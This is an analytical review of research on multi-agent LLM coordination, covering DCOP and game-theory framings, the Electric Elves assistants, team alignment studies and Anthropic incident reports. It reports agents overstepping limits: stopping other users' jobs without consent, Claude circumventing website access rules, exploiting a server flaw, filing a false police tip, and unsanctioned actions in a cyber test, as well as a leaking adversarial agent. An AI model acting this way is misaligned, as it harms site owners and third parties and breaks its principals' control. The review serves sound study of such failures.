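These figures don't support Nakamura and colleagues' claim that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system. A drop of 0.1 is negligible when scores vary by about 9 points between runs, and the researchers themselves describe the reductions as not significant. Attacks on other parts of the system worked much better. An agent revealed another agent's private information on request despite instructions not to, and flooding the agents with text caused a failure in all 30 runs.

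### Separate agents for separate users

Agents can harm each other without colluding or attacking, simply because each serves a different person. *Worse Together* compares separate agents with a single coordinator in 77 scenarios where users compete for a shared resource but could reach a reasonable compromise. The separate agents in the table could message each other.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
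|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget for researchers' jobs | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Testing capacity before a software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Appointments at a fully booked clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one. In a fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings in which one user had made a specific request. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the team did.

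With the shared token budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so a DCOP that counted only the value of finished jobs would favor this behavior. If users have a right to decide about their own jobs, the DCOP has to include that right as a hard constraint.

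Yet most of the successful remedies didn't change what the agents stood to gain. In the group-order environment, other agents had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context when it committed in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. The researchers reran failed cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent without the check. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent.

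At the clinic, telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised success to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators. With the token budget, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let teams serving four or eight users outperform the coordinator. These failures look more like breakdowns in coordination and neglect of shared work than selfishness. If selfishness had been the main problem, a rule about reading messages probably wouldn't have helped so much.

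### When game theory is the better model

A DCOP specifies which joint plan is best for the group, while game theory predicts what agents will do if each pursues its own interests. A DCOP is the natural choice when one organization owns all the agents, or when the principals have agreed on how to add up their costs and can check that the agents follow the protocol. Game theory is more useful when an agent's principal can gain from a false report that nobody can check.

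The same group of agents may need both models. In the records example, anyone with access to the logs can check whether the deletion came after the report, but nobody outside the invoice agent's firm can easily check what a late invoice would have cost. The ordering rules can therefore remain hard constraints, while the agents need payments, audits or some other reason to report their costs honestly.

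Without payments, no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more alternatives can make honesty the best strategy in every case, unless one participant decides the outcome alone. This result is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites. Petcu and colleagues describe the VCG mechanism, which uses payments, as the only known general method for optimizing with self-interested agents that have private information. Principals who won't accept payments therefore have to restrict what agents can claim or verify their claims.

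Game theory also considers whether a principal would accept the plan. The best plan for the group may leave one agent worse off than if it had refused to take part. Grubshtein and Meisels, in *A distributed cooperative approach for optimizing a family of network games*, combine the two approaches for a special class of problems. Their asymmetric DCOP guarantees each agent at least as much as it would gain in a Bayesian equilibrium, where all agents act in their own interest with incomplete information about each other. An agent that would otherwise expect the equilibrium outcome therefore has a reason to cooperate.

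Cooperation can also harm people no agent represents. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes language-model pricing agents that reached above-competitive prices without instructions to collude. If the sellers' agents solved a DCOP with profit as the reward, high prices could be the optimal joint plan, because the total reward would not include customers' losses.

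Game theory's predictions depend on agents recognizing and following their own best strategy, but the auction experiments suggest that language-model agents don't always do so. An agent might lie or report honestly even when the opposite would serve it better. A payment rule designed for rational agents therefore needs testing with the models that will use it.

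## What agents do when obligations cannot all be met, in tests and in use

Even honest agents can have conflicting obligations, or find that something blocks the only way to meet them. They then have to recognize the problem and hand the decision to a principal early enough for the answer to be useful. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned how hard this is in 2000, when they deployed personal assistants called the Electric Elves for their own use.

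### The Electric Elves

Ten members of a research group used the system heavily from June to December of that year, as Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its hardest decision was whether the user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but might not answer when asked, leaving everyone else waiting in the meeting room.

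The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which kept the other people at the meeting waiting too. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself, but this caused worse problems. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Another reached the time limit and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, and a fourth volunteered its user for a presentation that the user didn't want to give.

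The time limit was based on the assumption that any decision is better than none, although a wrong cancellation does far more damage than a short delay. The 50 postponements happened because each one did little harm and Friday never added up the total.

### When to act, wait or ask

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that hand over a decision, take it back or delay the deadline for making it. Friday might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and only then make the decision itself. The value of a strategy is the expected quality of the final decision, minus the harm done by keeping others waiting and by any postponement. Friday should take a decision back once the harm from further waiting would outweigh the benefit of the user's better judgment.

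The best strategy therefore depends on how quickly the user is likely to reply. Users took five minutes on average at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. The table gives the model's values for four situations.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
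| Small, outside the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, outside the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The very large negative numbers come from an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The other columns are more informative. Asking first is worth two to three times as much as acting at once when the user is in the office, but it gains nothing when the user is away and the meeting is large. Postponing is a mistake in that case.

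The new version monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. It never repeated the four failures, and its remaining mistakes were mostly things like asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but it's a before-and-after comparison in one small group, and the users included the people who built the system.

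Friday could also always fall back on deciding for itself. Agents with conflicting obligations often lack that authority, so they have to ask their principals early, and the principals have to agree beforehand on what happens if no reply comes.

The Electric Elves had a simple version of such an agreement. Users could forbid certain actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to ask them in particular situations. Friday then chose the best strategy that obeyed those rules.

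### Two ways to be wrong about an impossible task

An agent misses an impossibility if no valid plan exists but it keeps trying or presents a plan as valid. It raises a false alarm if it declares a solvable problem impossible. A complete algorithm makes neither error if it has the right constraints and enough time.

An agent's miss rate and false alarm rate both matter because conflicts may be rare. Suppose 5 problems in 100 are infeasible, and an agent misses a fifth of those and raises a false alarm on a tenth of the rest. It will report 4 real conflicts and 9 or 10 false ones. About 70 percent of its reports will be wrong, and a principal who sees only the reports might reasonably stop reading them.

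Measuring both rates requires a mix of solvable and unsolvable problems. *AgentsNet* and *MAGPIE* used only solvable tasks, so they can't show whether agents fail to recognize an impossible one. The system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test called Impossible Tasks for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). But if a test contains only impossible tasks, a model that gave up on everything would get a perfect score.

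A group can also get stuck on a problem that has a solution. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir studied this in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, using a logic puzzle about the resident, color, pet and drink of each of four houses. One of three agents had equivalences (the house with the bird is the house where someone drinks milk), another had clues about position, and the third had exclusions. A language model planner chose which agent to question in each round.

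| Agents answering the planner | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Unjustified eliminations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in English | 48 | 13 | 4 | Solved |
| Language models, clues in logical notation | 40 | 14 | 12 | Solved |
| Logic programs | 31 | 5 | 0 | Stuck |

These are single representative runs, so they don't give error rates. In the failed run, the planner could see a count of rounds without progress, but it kept asking similar questions until the software ended the run. It neither recovered nor concluded that it needed help. The language-model agents succeeded partly by ruling out options that their own clues didn't exclude. That happened to help here, but an agent that does the same with obligations could rule out a valid plan and report a conflict that doesn't exist.

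The planner can solve the puzzle by simply asking the agent with the exclusions, then the one with the equivalences, then the one with the positions, and then the first again, provided that each agent draws every conclusion it can and knows that no two houses share a value. Osama and colleagues blame the planner for the failure, and I expect a fixed rotation would have done better. But the run also got stuck when the planner could ask about several variables at once, so the logic programs may have drawn fewer conclusions than they could have.

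### Teams whose goals conflict

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models goals that were impossible to meet at the same time. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them had sepsis, the program could catch at most half the cases. The agents could have discovered the conflict from their training data, where the same calculation shows that the program could catch at most about 59 percent of cases.

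The study measured which goal the agents sacrificed, but not whether any agent pointed out the conflict. A single agent usually protected patients better than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

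A second task, recommending news articles, reversed part of that pattern. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaved alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved in a team on another task. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that teams were better at business goals and worse aligned across 12 tasks.

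The news task also shows why it matters which goals conflict. The agents had to keep misinformation to 5 percent of the 50 recommended articles and reach 5 million views. The views target was impossible, because even the 50 most-viewed articles in the test set had only about 4.3 million views together. Giving up the limit on misinformation could raise views, but never enough to meet the target. The agents couldn't have proved this, because they built the recommender without seeing the test articles, but a principal who knew it would probably have dropped the views target.

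To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, even though a team had nine agents who could have done them. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the work and to ignore problems elsewhere, explain them away or leave them to others.

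The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviors. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
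| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears, which fits the idea that responsibility had become too diffuse. The safety document seems instead to have made the agents more cautious in general. This is a statistical association, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgments even though it was required to quote evidence. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

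The most reliable remedy was combining a safety document with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, and neither did a rule that programmers must escalate safety concerns to the manager. One likely reason is that a programmer who never runs the whole system has no concern to escalate. For agents with interacting obligations, this suggests making one agent responsible for checking the joint plan, as well as telling all of them to speak up. The evidence so far comes only from Claude models.

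### Restrictions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it shouldn't have: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind an access restriction, and getting around a limit on its own web tool. In three of the four, Claude got past a barrier when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

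The form cases differ a little because the problem was an action Claude should not have taken. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

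In constraint optimization terms, a website's access rule is a hard constraint that belongs to the site's owner, and the person who gave Claude the task can't waive it. Claude in effect treated the rule as a soft constraint, and finishing the task outweighed the penalty for breaking it.

Like the $47,000 bill that Ye and Tan describe, these cases show that a behavior happens, but not how often. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many times Claude encountered a restriction, including the times it stopped or asked. Without a comparison group, the reports also can't show whether another model, different instructions or a person in the same position would have done better.

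*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others as severe. Four in 481 million isn't the chance that Claude will cross a line when something blocks its task, because the search deliberately included many kinds of transcript in which that situation may never have come up. Incidents are also hard to find, and an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

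The UK AI Security Institute's tests come closer to giving a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. Because the test was a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards turned off, this rate is weak evidence of how an agent scheduling an audit would behave.

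### What a complete algorithm would have done

The table compares these cases with the behavior of a complete algorithm such as asynchronous backtracking.

| Situation | Complete algorithm | Observed behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The goals conflict | Proves that no valid plan exists | Claude teams built a program that sacrificed part of a goal |
| A rule blocks the task | Never breaks the rule | Claude sometimes found a way around it |
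| The search has stalled | Continues until it finds a plan or a proof | A planner repeated similar questions until a counter stopped it |
| Nobody replies | May wait forever | Friday first waited forever, then acted too soon |

Part of the difference is that an algorithm chooses only from the options in its problem. If the deletion agent's options are days 1 to 4, an algorithm can't decide to copy the records somewhere else and delete the originals on time, but a language-model agent can think of that. A new option is useful when it is legitimate, such as asking a website's owner for access, and harmful when it only evades the rule.

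The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the language models, because the algorithm starts with constraints that someone has already written down and labeled as hard, while Claude had to work out which restrictions were binding.

### How often to escalate

If interrupting a principal does 1 unit of harm and a wrong decision by the agent would do 50, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance of being wrong is above 2 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the wrong decision would do only 2 units of harm. This assumes that the principal replies promptly and correctly, and that asking one question doesn't affect the next.

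The last assumption is doubtful. Scerri and colleagues point out that a user who is handed many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. A false alarm therefore wastes the minute it takes to read and can also delay the answer to a real conflict. The harm from too few escalations is harder to see, because nobody is annoyed at the time and the principals may learn that an agent broke a duty only when the regulator writes to them.

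When the researchers varied the cost of changing a meeting, Friday asked most often at intermediate costs. At low costs it could safely change the meeting without asking, and at high costs it could safely leave the meeting alone. Friday also asked less when it expected a slow reply, and decided everything itself when the expected delay was long enough. That makes sense for a meeting, but it would be a bad rule for an obligation that only someone else can waive, because a principal who is slow to answer hasn't given permission.

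Agents can reduce both missed impossibilities and false alarms by checking before they escalate. If each agent compares a proposed plan with its own hard constraints, the group catches a missed impossibility before anyone acts on the plan. If an agent that reports a conflict has to name the rules involved, and the principals allow one program to see them, a solver can often test those few rules in moments and dismiss a false alarm without anyone having to look at it.
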